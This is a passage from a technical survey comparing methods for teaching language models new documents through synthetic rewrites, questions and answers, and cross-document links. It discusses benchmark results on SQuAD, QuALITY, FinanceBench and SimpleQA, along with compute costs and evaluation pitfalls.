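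Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write the prompts as well. They repeated the single-passage test with Qwen3-8B and left the passage out of the training text. The model's best prompt reached 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the human-written request for rewrites. The model's prompts also quickly became similar, even when it could see a record of its best and worst earlier ones.

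SEAL needs questions with known answers only to train its generator. The trained generator can then work on passages without them, as it did in the test. It is unclear how well a generator trained on short encyclopedia passages would handle documents such as a company's contracts.

### Study strategies for each document

In Active Reading, the generator devises its own study strategies for each document and gets no reward. To compare this with simpler methods, Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words with each method and finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on them for 20,000 steps, mixing in 10% ordinary pretraining text. The table gives the share of correct answers. For FinanceBench, it gives one result for questions that only require recalling a piece of information and another for the full set, which also includes numerical and logical reasoning.

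| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, information | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| No finetuning, documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

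On SimpleWikiQA, Llama 3.1 8B finetuned with Active Reading matched the same model with the documents in its prompt. That is a weak baseline, because Llama 3.1 8B is a base model, with no training in following instructions. The larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 90.6% correctly with the documents in its prompt, so a more capable model could find most of the answers there. On FinanceBench, the finetuned model scored far below even the weak baseline, especially on the full set of questions.

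Active Reading scored higher than the questions-and-answers method, even though the questions-and-answers text covered the most answers. Lin and colleagues measured coverage on 100 of the SimpleWikiQA questions by having a larger model judge whether each generated text contained the answer. They suspect Active Reading did better because its text was more varied, since the texts it generated about the same document shared fewer word sequences. It also kept improving with more text, up to 4 billion words, while paraphrases and questions and answers levelled off.

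Using a stronger model to generate the training text didn't help. The 8B model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from the 70B model. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more easily from text close to what it already understands.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the collection. Adding 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia pages to the training set substantially lowered accuracy on the same questions, although the larger set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more pretraining text recovered the loss. Training an 8B model on 1 trillion tokens generated from 6 million Wikipedia articles then raised its accuracy on the full SimpleQA test, from which SimpleWikiQA comes, from 7.3% to 23.5%. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times larger, scores 17.1%. The 8B model's score is still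 far below the 66% that the same method reached on a small collection, though Wikipedia may not answer every question in the full test.

### Seven fixed prompts and 120 million tokens

SPA, Tang and colleagues' method, is simpler than SEAL and Active Reading because it runs the same seven prompts repeatedly. On SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to 3,200 texts about each passage, for a total of 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times as many as the passages contain. Tang and colleagues gave the same number of tokens to the competing methods they ran themselves. For QuALITY, they finetuned Llama 3 8B on 455 million tokens, mostly from the open model gpt-oss-120b, and for MultiHop-RAG they used 15 million tokens from GPT-4o-mini. EntiGraph, in the table below, is Yang and colleagues' method of writing about pairs and groups of things in a document.

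| Method | SQuAD | QuALITY | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5-7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 31.31% | 39.27% | 60.91% | 73.16% |
| Rephrasings | 86.86% | | | |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% | 52.33% | | |
| SEAL | 74.23% | | | |
| EntiGraph | | 56.22% | 85.42% | 84.31% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% | 83.33% | 84.44% |
| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% | 86.64% | 88.36% |

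Qwen2.5-7B scores 91.38% on SQuAD questions with the passages in its prompt. After finetuning with SPA, it scores 91.27% without them, one fewer correct answer out of 974. Finetuning on plain questions and answers came within 16 questions of SPA, and Active Reading came within 10. With this much text, it seems that any reasonably varied method works on short factual passages and the choice of prompts makes little difference.

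The QuALITY scores are much lower. A 5,000-token story contains many more details than a 150-token passage, and the questions often require more than looking up a name or date. On MultiHop-RAG, the models answered 61% and 73% of the questions correctly before finetuning, so many answers must be easy to guess or already known. SPA's prompts cover one article at a time, so its gains on this test don't come from generated text that connects articles.

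Tang and colleagues also tested each prompt individually on SQuAD, with 22 million tokens for each. Accuracy ranged from 78.95% for explanations of key concepts to 85.52% for implications, compared with 87.68% for all seven together. They then removed the weakest prompts one by one while keeping the amount of text fixed. The scores were 86.06%, 87.27%, 87.68%, 85.01%, 88.19% and 85.52%, with no clear pattern, which suggests that a difference of one or two points means little. On QuALITY, the subset that did best on SQuAD, which contained only implications and critical-thinking questions, scored slightly worse than all seven prompts.

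### Why SEAL stops improving

In Tang and colleagues' tests, SEAL beat both SPA and Active Reading when there were only a few texts per passage. SPA overtook SEAL at around 27 texts per passage, and SEAL then levelled off while SPA and Active Reading kept improving.

Tang and colleagues noticed that many of SEAL's texts were nearly the same, and measured this on five passages. One measure was the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a compression program makes a text. These programs shorten repeated material, so a high ratio means the text is repetitive.

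| Method | Compression ratio | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 19.2 | 74.23% |
| Questions and answers | 9.0 | 89.63% |
| Rephrasings | 5.1 | 86.86% |
| SPA | 4.4 | 91.27% |
| Active Reading | 4.2 | 90.25% |

SEAL's text was also the most repetitive on the other three measures, including one based only on grammatical patterns. Tang and colleagues call this diversity collapse and attribute it to training the generator repeatedly on selected text.

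SEAL's procedure makes this plausible. It scores each list separately and keeps the one that taught the model most, so the generator isn't rewarded for writing lists that differ from one another. This is fine if the target model will train on one list per passage, which is how SEAL measures success. If it trains on 3,200, most of them repeat what it has already learned, so their loss is low and they hardly change the weights.

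Lack of variety can't be the only factor, however, because questions and answers were much more repetitive than rephrasings but led to higher accuracy. Their format may make up for some of the repetition, since it matches the test.

### Questions for recall, documents for facts

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared finetuning on questions and answers with finetuning on three kinds of generated document: rephrasings, EntiGraph passages and Active Reading texts. For each, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million tokens about the QuALITY stories. Every method's performance levelled off below that of RAG.

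With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, questions and answers taught the model more per token than any of the documents. This contradicts Lin and colleagues, who found Active Reading far better. Han and colleagues think the difference lies in the answers. Theirs include a short explanation, and accuracy was poor when they trained on bare answers. Lin and colleagues' prompt asked for answers "as concise as possible". Explanations probably help because they train the model to write down relevant facts before answering, which Allen-Zhu and Li found important for using stored knowledge, and because they match the test, which asks for an explanation and then an answer.

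Switching to a 70B generator improved the documents by 4.5% on average but the questions and answers by only 0.1%. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions in all experiments, so the larger model wrote only the answers. The comparison therefore can't show whether better questions would have helped.

Han and colleagues proposed that questions and answers mainly teach the model how to recall facts, which is much the same skill for any subject, while documents mainly teach the facts. They tested this in several ways:

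- Mixing the three kinds of document gave little improvement over Active Reading alone, as one would expect if they all do the same job.
- Half questions and answers and half Active Reading documents, both from the 70B generator, reached 67.0% at 700 million tokens, compared with 65.3% for RAG. Other proportions did worse.
- Questions and answers about LongHealth's medical documents, mixed with Active Reading documents about the QuALITY stories, gave better results on QuALITY than the documents alone. This is good evidence for a general recall skill, though the comparison counts only the tokens about QuALITY, so the mixed run had more training text in total.
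- Questions and answers about the QuALITY stories worked better still, so they teach some facts too.

A separate line of work also suggests that recall is a general skill. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, finetuned a model on one set of documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions about them. They subtracted the weights before the reinforcement learning from the weights after it, and added the difference to a model that they had finetuned on other documents:

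final weights = weights after finetuning on the new documents + (weights after reinforcement learning − weights before it)

Tang, Wang and Zhang's model, which had no reinforcement learning on the test passages, correctly answered 56.9% of the questions in SEAL's single-passage test, compared with 47.0% for SEAL. Both methods use reinforcement learning, but SEAL uses it to improve the training text, while Tang, Wang and Zhang use it to improve how the model answers.

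Han and colleagues then noticed that Active Reading varies the style of its texts but often returns to the same topics. They made a small change, called Focal Rewriting, which adds one of the generated questions to each prompt with an instruction to focus on it. The documents became more varied in both wording and content, and accuracy on QuALITY rose to 68.2%.

### Closed-book answers against RAG

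Han and colleagues compared their full recipe with RAG on three document collections, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For RAG, they used each model as it was before finetuning. A search model picked the 128 text chunks most relevant to a question, and a second model chose eight of these for the prompt.

| Collection | Model | RAG | Finetuned, closed-book | Finetuned, with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
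| QuALITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

The finetuned model beat RAG in five of the six cases, but several of the leads are small. The FinanceBench test has 150 questions, so Llama's lead of 4.6 points is about seven questions. On LongHealth, Llama's lead is about five questions out of 400. The strongest evidence is Llama's lead on QuALITY, about 134 of 4,609 questions.

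RAG with eight chunks is also a weak baseline. A question about a character's motives may depend on the whole story, which at about 6,000 tokens would fit in the prompt. Better search or a stronger reader would raise the RAG score, as the 70B model did for Lin and colleagues. They concluded that a substantial gap remained between RAG and closed-book answers, partly because their own baseline always gave the model the right documents.

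The more convincing result is in the last column of the table, where finetuning and RAG together beat either one alone in all six cases, and beat RAG alone by up to 10 points on LongHealth. A developer who already has a search system would therefore probably gain more from adding finetuning to it than from replacing it.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Han and colleagues' 68.2% on QuALITY isn't directly comparable with the 57.03% that Tang and colleagues got with SPA. Both studies used the same stories, but Han and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while Tang and colleagues finetuned the older Llama 3 8B, a base model. The studies also used different generators, amounts of text and test prompts. Some of the 11-point gap may come from a better recipe, but measuring how much would require running both recipes in the same set-up.

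FinanceBench is an even clearer example. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3.1 8B base model with the right documents in its prompt scored 44.4%. In Han and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 48.0% even though it had to search for the documents, which should be harder. The first study used GPT-4o to grade the answers and the second used Qwen3-14B, and they asked different sets of questions. The change in set-up shifted the reference score by more than many methods improve results.

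Grading can also matter a lot. Base models often keep writing after they answer a question. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that Chrysler ended its full-sized luxury model in 1981, then made up another question and answered it. The grader marked the whole output wrong but accepted the first paragraph alone. Tang and colleagues therefore graded only first paragraphs on SQuAD, unlike Zweiger and colleagues. For SEAL with 200 passages and five texts each, Zweiger and colleagues' June 2025 paper reports 43.8%, while Tang and colleagues report 58.2%.

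Results can shift even when researchers reuse the same data and code. Tang and colleagues retrained a model on EntiGraph's published data with EntiGraph's own code and got 54.50% on QuALITY, compared with 56.22% in the original paper. That difference is about twice SPA's lead over EntiGraph in the main comparison. When they used their own code on the same data, they got 55.64%, still below SPA's score.

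Several of these papers also chose settings based on test scores. Lin and colleagues reported the best of the versions they saved during training, and Han and colleagues reported the best of several learning rates. Each method's reported scores are therefore slightly higher than a developer without the test questions could expect.

Comparisons within one paper are therefore the most reliable, but even these depend on how carefully the researchers implemented the rival methods. Finetuning on generated questions and answers did much worse than Active Reading in Lin and colleagues' tests, slightly better on QuALITY in Tang and colleagues' tests, and better with an 8B generator in Han and colleagues' tests.

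### What the extra text costs

The number of synthetic tokens a model needs to match RAG depends strongly on its size. Han and colleagues finetuned four Qwen3 models on up to 88 million tokens about QuALITY, and accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the text doubled. They extended these curves to estimate how much text each model would need, as a multiple of the 1.6 million tokens in the stories: 813 times for the 1.7B model, 177 times for the 4B, 142 times for the 8B and 102 times for the 14B. These estimates are rough because they all lie beyond the range the experiments covered, the first far beyond it.

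Han and colleagues also give a formula for the computing work, in basic arithmetic operations:

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

Generating a synthetic token takes about two operations per generator parameter, and training on it takes about six per target-model parameter. Their largest run used a 70B generator to write 700 million tokens for an 8B model, which comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 chip running at its full theoretical speed would need 18.5 hours.

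The same formula, applied to the four estimates with a 70B generator, gives these H100 hours:

| Target model | Synthetic tokens | Writing the text | Training on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1,301 million | 25.6 | 1.9 | 27 |
| 4B | 283 million | 5.6 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 8B | 227 million | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 14B | 163 million | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5 |

The 1.7B and 14B models take about the same amount of training. Park and colleagues also found that models above a certain size need similar compute to reach the same accuracy. But the smallest model needs eight times as much text as the largest, and generating the text with a 70B model is the main expense, so the smallest model is the most expensive to teach, by a factor of about five. It may still save money overall if it answers millions of questions, because it costs less to run.

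These figures are too low, because chips rarely reach their theoretical speed and the formula leaves out reading the source. A generator that doesn't cache a 6,000-token story must process the whole story each time it writes a 1,000-token text.

The FinanceBench reports that Han and colleagues used contain about 22 million tokens, so an 8B model would need about 3 billion synthetic tokens at a ratio of 142 synthetic tokens per source token. The last few points of accuracy require the most text. On SQuAD, SPA reached 87.68% with 22 million tokens, and going from there to 91.27% took more than five times as much text.

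## Tests of inferences that join several documents

Rewriting one document at a time can teach a model nearly everything in a short passage, as SPA did on SQuAD. But some questions need facts from two documents, as in the worked example about what pelds eat. If the generator gets only one document at a time, the target model has to connect the facts itself.

### The number of possible links

A corpus of N documents contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of documents gives about four times as many pairs. The number of groups of three grows even faster.

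| Corpus | Documents | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example about pelds | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 609 | 185,136 | 37 million |
| Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy | 2,200 | 2.4 million | 1.8 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 6.7 million | 22 trillion | 50 quintillion |

Zhou and colleagues' WRAP++ dataset has about 344 tokens for each pair of pages. At that rate, covering every pair of MultiHop-RAG articles would take 64 million tokens, about half of what SPA used for 200 short passages. Covering every pair of Wikipedia pages would take 7.7 quadrillion tokens, about 500 times the pretraining data of a leading open model in 2024.

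Most pairs of documents have no useful connection, so the useful ones are hard to find in a large corpus. In global augmentation, the generator looks for them by rereading the whole corpus for each document, and it may still miss most of them. In the hierarchy, its text about each document would have to cover about 1,100 pairs on average to include them all.

### Facts that a model learns separately

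Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether a finetuned model can join two new facts when no training text joins them. They invented 693 chains, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The test question asks in which city Russ's spouse was born. This is a two-hop question because the model must recall that Russ's spouse is Hay and then where Hay was born.

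For 450 of the chains, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step. These chains were meant to teach the model to join facts. The other 243 chains contributed only their two facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

Balesni and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance on the two-hop questions about the 243 chains. Llama and Qwen gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question. Training on 450 joined answers did not help the models join the remaining facts.

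Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes on Llama 3 8B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so after it retrieves Hay's name, it can look up the birthplace only if a later layer stores it. They therefore trained only early layers on the marriages and only later layers on the birthplaces, but this didn't help. They also added a training objective that pushed the model to represent the spouse internally while processing the question. The model learned to do this for couples in its training questions but not for other couples. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents a name differently when it is the answer to one fact than when it is the starting point of another.

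The model did better when both facts were in the same training document, with the marriage first, and got some of the direct questions right even when sentences about the couple's height and hobbies separated the two facts. Accuracy dropped when facts about three other couples came in between, and fell back to chance with ten. A shared document may help because, under the loss formula, the model learns to predict "Showing" from everything earlier in the same example, including "Russ". Splitting documents into single sentences removes this benefit, so a generated sentence has to state the joined conclusion.

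Llama 3 8B also joined some facts when it already knew one of them from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues finetuned it on invented people with real attributes, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, such as when her favourite language was released. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. Links between two new documents are therefore most at risk, since a model can sometimes connect a new document to common knowledge without help.

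This ability improves only slowly with more pretraining. In a 2026 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, two-hop answers without written reasoning began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Even in those runs, the advantage over guessing mostly disappeared with 500 tokens of background text. Leading models are much larger, and the experiments with invented couples don't settle how well they would do.

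### EntiGraph joins facts within one document

EntiGraph was an early attempt to write out such links on a large scale. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo list the entities in a document, then write passages about every pair on the list and some groups of three. They mixed 10% ordinary pretraining text into the training data to reduce forgetting.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a toy model. It has a set of things, some of them related to each other in the source text, and a learner that memorises the relations it trains on but infers nothing. In each round, the generator picks two things at random. If a chain of stated relations connects them, the generator writes out the relation between the starting point and everything else on the chain. The share of relations that the learner has memorised grows quickly, then more slowly, and levels off when it includes everything that follows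 from the source. With 100 things and an average of three stated relations each, the source contains 3% of the possible relations, and the learner's share levels off at about 90%.

Yang and colleagues used their EntiGraph method to generate 455 million tokens with GPT-4 from the 265 QuALITY texts, which have 1.3 million tokens, and trained Llama 3 8B on the result. Closed-book accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, with about the same gain each time the amount of generated text doubled. Training on the original texts alone lowered accuracy, and training on paraphrases raised it much more slowly. GPT-4 scored 51.30% without the texts, so the gain can't have come entirely from its own knowledge. Giving the original Llama model a search system raised its accuracy to 60.35%, so EntiGraph achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval.

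Later comparisons have been less favourable to EntiGraph. Tang and colleagues got slightly better results with SPA, even though their generator costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4-turbo. In a test in Yang and colleagues' own appendix, simple questions and answers also did better than EntiGraph at 27 million tokens.

Neither result tests links between documents. Each QuALITY question is about one story, and Yang and colleagues confirm that each EntiGraph passage involves only one document. If each of the 265 texts had 30 listed items, EntiGraph would choose from 115,275 pairs within texts, or 0.4% of the 31.6 million pairs in the whole collection. Yang and colleagues show one answer in which their model compares a journalist's writing on dentistry with his writing on the film *Fight Club*, using two articles it had trained on. But they chose this example, and the model could recall each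 article in turn as it wrote.

### WRAP++ joins facts from linked pages

Zhou and colleagues used Wikipedia's links to find about 9.6 million pairs of pages that link to each other and 232 million pairs that share a third page. Together these are about one in 93,000 of all possible pairs.

The generator must write questions that need both pages, without using outside knowledge, and each answer has to state the facts before the conclusion. In one example, based on the pages for the composer Ludwig Göransson and the film *Oppenheimer*, the question is which films won second Oscars for the original composer of *Tenet* and for his replacement. The answer is *Dune* for Hans Zimmer and *Oppenheimer* for Göransson. Neither page seems likely to cover Zimmer's Oscar history, so the generator may have used outside knowledge despite the rule.

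Zhou and colleagues trained two OLMo-3 models on the result and tested them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each score is the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of 128 attempts.

| Training text | Synthetic tokens | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.76 | 42.35 |
| Questions from single pages | 5.4 billion | 39.55 | 44.43 |
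| Questions from single pages, more prompts | 17.4 billion | 43.69 | 47.91 |
| WRAP++ | 82.7 billion | 49.13 | 53.97 |

This measure is generous, because a model that answers a question correctly once in 200 attempts on average has a 47% chance of passing when given 128 attempts. In a smaller run using only pairs that share a third page, the 7B model scored 44.36% with 128 attempts but 15.74% with eight. The scores measure whether a fact is somewhere in the model, but a user who asks once will see far fewer correct answers.

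The comparison also mixes the effect of joining pages with the effect of having much more text. In smaller runs of about 8 billion tokens each, the 7B model scored as follows:

| Training text, about 8 billion tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| Two related pages, one after the other | 35.43 |
| The same linked-page questions, with both pages placed before them | 38.93 |
| Wikipedia pages, unchanged | 39.23 |
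| Questions from single pages, more prompts | 42.63 |
| Questions from random pairs of pages | 43.46 |
| Questions from linked pairs of pages | 45.11 |
| Questions from linked pairs, written by a larger generator | 47.70 |

At equal length, questions from linked pairs beat questions from single pages by 2.48 points, less than half their lead in the full runs. Using a larger generator added slightly more than 2.48 points. Questions from random pairs still did a little better than those from single pages. Placing the source pages before the questions removed most of the gain, the same contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found with invented news. Putting two related pages side by side taught the model almost nothing, so the benefit depends on writing out the connection.

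SimpleQA's questions are about individual facts, so these results don't show that the model can answer questions that require combining information from several pages. The gain may come from repetition in varied contexts, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies. The average page appears in about 72 pairs, so its facts appear in training next to many different subjects.

Zhou and colleagues argue that methods using single pages can't catch up with methods that join several, because they run out of material. Whether they run out depends on the prompts. WRAP++ generated about ten tokens for each token of Wikipedia, while Tang and colleagues generated about 4,000 for each token of their SQuAD passages, one passage at a time, and accuracy kept rising. Generating that much for all of Wikipedia would be far too expensive, so at that scale researchers have to choose which text to generate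 first.

### Does MultiHop-RAG need joined facts?

MultiHop-RAG's questions are meant to require information from several articles. SPA, which rewrites one article at a time, beat EntiGraph on them by one to four points. But EntiGraph also works on one article at a time, so the comparison doesn't show whether a generator would do better if it were given several documents together.

The scores are also weak evidence about how well models join documents if the questions don't require it. The models answered most of the questions before training on any of the articles. One of Tang and colleagues' sample questions asks which company, covered by three news outlets, held most of its assets in a cryptocurrency token called FTT, took losses to make a related company look better, and was that company's customer, payment processor and market maker. The answer is Alameda Research. Every clue describes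 the same company, so a model that has learned one of the articles well may not need the others.

The question is more like the ones about a gene shared by two drugs, which Dai and colleagues' finetuned models mostly got right, than the chained questions, which those models mostly got wrong. One sample question isn't enough to show what the rest of the benchmark is like, though the high scores before finetuning also suggest that its questions are closer to the shared-gene kind.

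Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy is a more direct test, and there the global prompt did only modestly better than the local one. The target model may often be able to connect the facts itself, which is easier with the hierarchy's overlapping facts than with the invented marriages. The generator may also have written out too few of the tested conclusions because there were so many possible pairs.

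To separate these explanations, researchers would need to generate equal amounts of text from single documents and from groups of documents, then ask chained questions about new facts. Zhou and colleagues matched the amount of text but asked for single facts. Tang and colleagues used questions about several articles but had no method that joined the articles.

### Joining facts while answering

A developer can also let the target model combine facts from different documents when it answers. All four of Balesni and colleagues' models did well on the 243 held-out chains when they wrote the spouse's name before the city. This depended partly on training with step-by-step answers. When Balesni and colleagues removed those answers from Llama 3 8B's training data, the model recalled single facts about as well but did significantly worse on two-hop questions, even when it wrote out its reasoning.

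The generator could write worked answers that join only some of the documents, which would take less work than covering every pair. The target model could then use the same procedure to join the rest. The WRAP++ format already provides this kind of practice because each answer states the facts before the conclusion. The plan requires longer answers, and it fails if the model can't recall the connecting fact.

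Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning on questions about fictional worlds can also improve how well a model joins facts in its prompt. That would be more useful for the generator, which has the documents in its prompt, than for a model that must answer without them.

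## Tests of whether the model learns to infer or only stores answers

When an augmented model answers a closed-book question correctly, it may have inferred the answer from facts in its weights or recalled a sentence the generator wrote. In the worked example about pelds, the finetuning set contained "Pelds eat brask", so the target model could answer the test question without any inference. Questions about the augmented documents can't distinguish between these explanations, because the generator may have written any of the answers into the finetuning set.

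A developer can test whether a model learned to infer or only stored the generator's answers by asking about a corpus that the generator never processed. Suppose the developer finetunes a model on corpus A with augmentation and on corpus B without it, then asks for reversals and deductions from B. If the model learned from A how to draw such conclusions, it should do better on B than a model trained without any augmentation. If it only stored the generator's answers, it should do no better, because it has none for B.

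### Questions about a corpus without augmentation

Chaudhry and colleagues ran this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cut the hierarchy of invented categories to seven and made 50 copies with different names, which gave corpus A 350 categories and 7,140 documents. Corpus B had the same size and shape but new names, and five of its seven categories had a different kind of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute. The categories below them inherited the change.

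The model had to list every correct answer to a question, for example all the things that are abmes. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of listed answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the model lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has four correct answers and the model gives five answers, three of them correct, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Some of the correct answers appear in the training documents, so F1 partly measures memory. Measuring recall only on the answers that the documents don't state led to similar conclusions.

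Finetuning did poorly on this task, with or without augmentation. To try to improve both versions, Chaudhry and colleagues trained them further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to 974 questions about corpus A. They compared these models with one that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and with Gemini given the entire training set in its prompt.

To give the reasoning model examples to start from, a stronger Gemini model wrote trains of thought for ten questions. It already had the correct answers but wrote as if it were discovering them. After finetuning on these examples, the reasoning model also went through reinforcement learning on corpus A.

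The instructions for the examples contain a rule that imitates the reversal curse. Any fact recalled while reasoning about one thing must have that thing as its subject. In the example about pelds, the fact that brask grows only in the Tolm valley could be recalled while reasoning about brask, but the fact that every drane eats brask could not. The examples therefore teach the model to follow facts forward from one subject to the next, and to try other subjects when that fails.

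The results are in charts, and the table describes them in words. A strict reversal is one that the model can't work out in any other way.

| Questions | Corpus A, with augmentation | Corpus B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms and non-strict reversals | Reasoning did much better than augmentation | Reasoning did about as well as on A. Augmentation did no better than plain finetuning |
| Strict reversals | Augmentation did slightly better than finetuning and reasoning | Reasoning did better than augmentation but far worse than in-context learning |

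Augmentation gave no measurable gain on corpus B for any kind of question. The reasoning model, by contrast, had learned something it could apply to facts it had seen only as plain documents. On syllogisms about corpus A, it did about as well as the model that had the documents in its prompt.

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute augmentation's small lead on strict reversals to leakage. The generator had probably written sentences that matched the test questions exactly, so the model had trained on the answers. The lead disappeared on corpus B, which fits this explanation but is indirect evidence. A more direct test would be to delete every generated sentence that states a tested answer, train again and measure how much of the gain remains.

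The reasoning model could also have benefited from leakage. During reinforcement learning, it might write a held-out fact in its reasoning, answer correctly and get a reward that strengthens its memory of that fact. To protect corpus B from this, the experiment used a different opening phrase in the prompts for each corpus, and the model learned to reason only about things from the corpus that the phrase indicated. Its results on B are therefore better evidence of inference than its results on A.

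The comparison has two limitations. The augmented model had to answer without reasoning, so the experiment can't show how well a model with both augmentation and reasoning would do. Corpus B also has the same depth, branching and kinds of questions as corpus A, so only the facts were new to the reasoning model.

Balesni and colleagues similarly found that training models on combined facts about some invented couples didn't teach them to combine the facts about other couples.

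The skill of recalling facts does seem to carry over from one subject to another. Han and colleagues found that training on questions about medical documents helped a model answer questions about stories. This may be another reason why augmentation added nothing on corpus B. The plain finetuning baseline already included question-answer pairs and reinforcement learning, so both models had practised recall.

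### Guessing a name and checking it

The celebrity dataset consists entirely of strict reversals. Chaudhry and colleagues used 120 invented people, 60 of whom appeared only with the name before the description. They used 30 of these 60 for reinforcement learning and the other 30 for the test. They left out augmentation because generated reversals would have given the model the test answers. Plain finetuning failed, the reasoning model did clearly better, and putting the documents in the prompt worked best.

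The reasoning model guessed names and checked each one against the description. When asked about a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled one person after another, stated what each was known for and rejected more than twenty before it reached Dominic Mullins, the right answer. Every step went from name to description, the direction it had trained on, so it never had to recall a name from a description.

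Guessing and checking can fail if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers someone. The successful example shows signs of the second problem. In it, the model credits two people with writing the same series of mystery novels and two others with unearthing the same ancient city. It also attributes one person's restaurant chain to another man, then corrects itself. That correction may reflect the training examples, which deliberately included mistakes followed by corrections, but the model never corrects the two duplicate attributions.

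Even rare checking errors add up when there are many candidates. Suppose a model goes through all 120 names in random order, always recognises the right one, and stops at the first name it accepts. Suppose it also wrongly accepts 2% of the wrong names. The right name is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance of a correct answer is:

(1 − 0.98¹²⁰) / (120 × 0.02) ≈ 38%

With 10,000 names, the same calculation gives 0.5%. A company that wanted to find customers by description would need a model with a far more reliable memory, or a stored reversal for each customer.

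More attempts at each question raised the chance that at least one was right, but accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. A user who sees sixteen different answers has no easy way to pick the right one.

### The case for augmentation

The test on corpus B omits running the generator on that corpus, which a developer would do if they wanted a model to know it. Lampinen and colleagues present augmentation as a way to make the conclusions of a particular corpus easier to retrieve, so its failure to improve answers about other text doesn't count against that claim.

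On this view, the method is meant to produce leakage, which would invalidate only a claim that the model had learned to reverse facts.

Augmentation also adds no computation when someone asks a question. The reasoning about the free-diver took several hundred words to reach a two-word answer. With augmentation, the generator does comparable work once, before training, and the target model answers directly. Augmentation is also more reliable for strict reversals. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, which scored a set of given answers, augmented finetuning came close to a perfect score on reversed celebrity questions.

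The defence is weaker for questions that need several facts. Although augmentation had processed every document in corpus A, the reasoning model still did much better on syllogisms. This may be partly because the questions asked for complete lists. If the generator misses one item, the augmented model has to infer it, whereas a reasoning model can work through the facts again for each question.

Which method costs less also depends on how often the documents change. Augmentation has to be repeated for each new corpus, while Chaudhry and colleagues did the reasoning training once and then used the model on facts that had gone through ordinary finetuning only. A company that receives new reports every week therefore has more reason to train its model to reason, or to keep the reports available for the prompt.

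### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers both "Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" might store a single fact that it can use in either direction, or a separate entry for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse for evidence of how they store such facts. The models' training text contained no written reversals of the tested facts.

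Besides having Gemma 3 4B restore words from a blanked copy, as described earlier, they trained BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters, to fill in blanks directly, using the words on both sides. For the simplest dataset, made up of three-token facts such as "A > B", they trained small models from scratch instead. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions, where the answer is the source, meaning the item that comes first in the training sentence.

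| Dataset | Filling in blanks directly | Blanked copy, then the full sentence | Either method, source never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented animals | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

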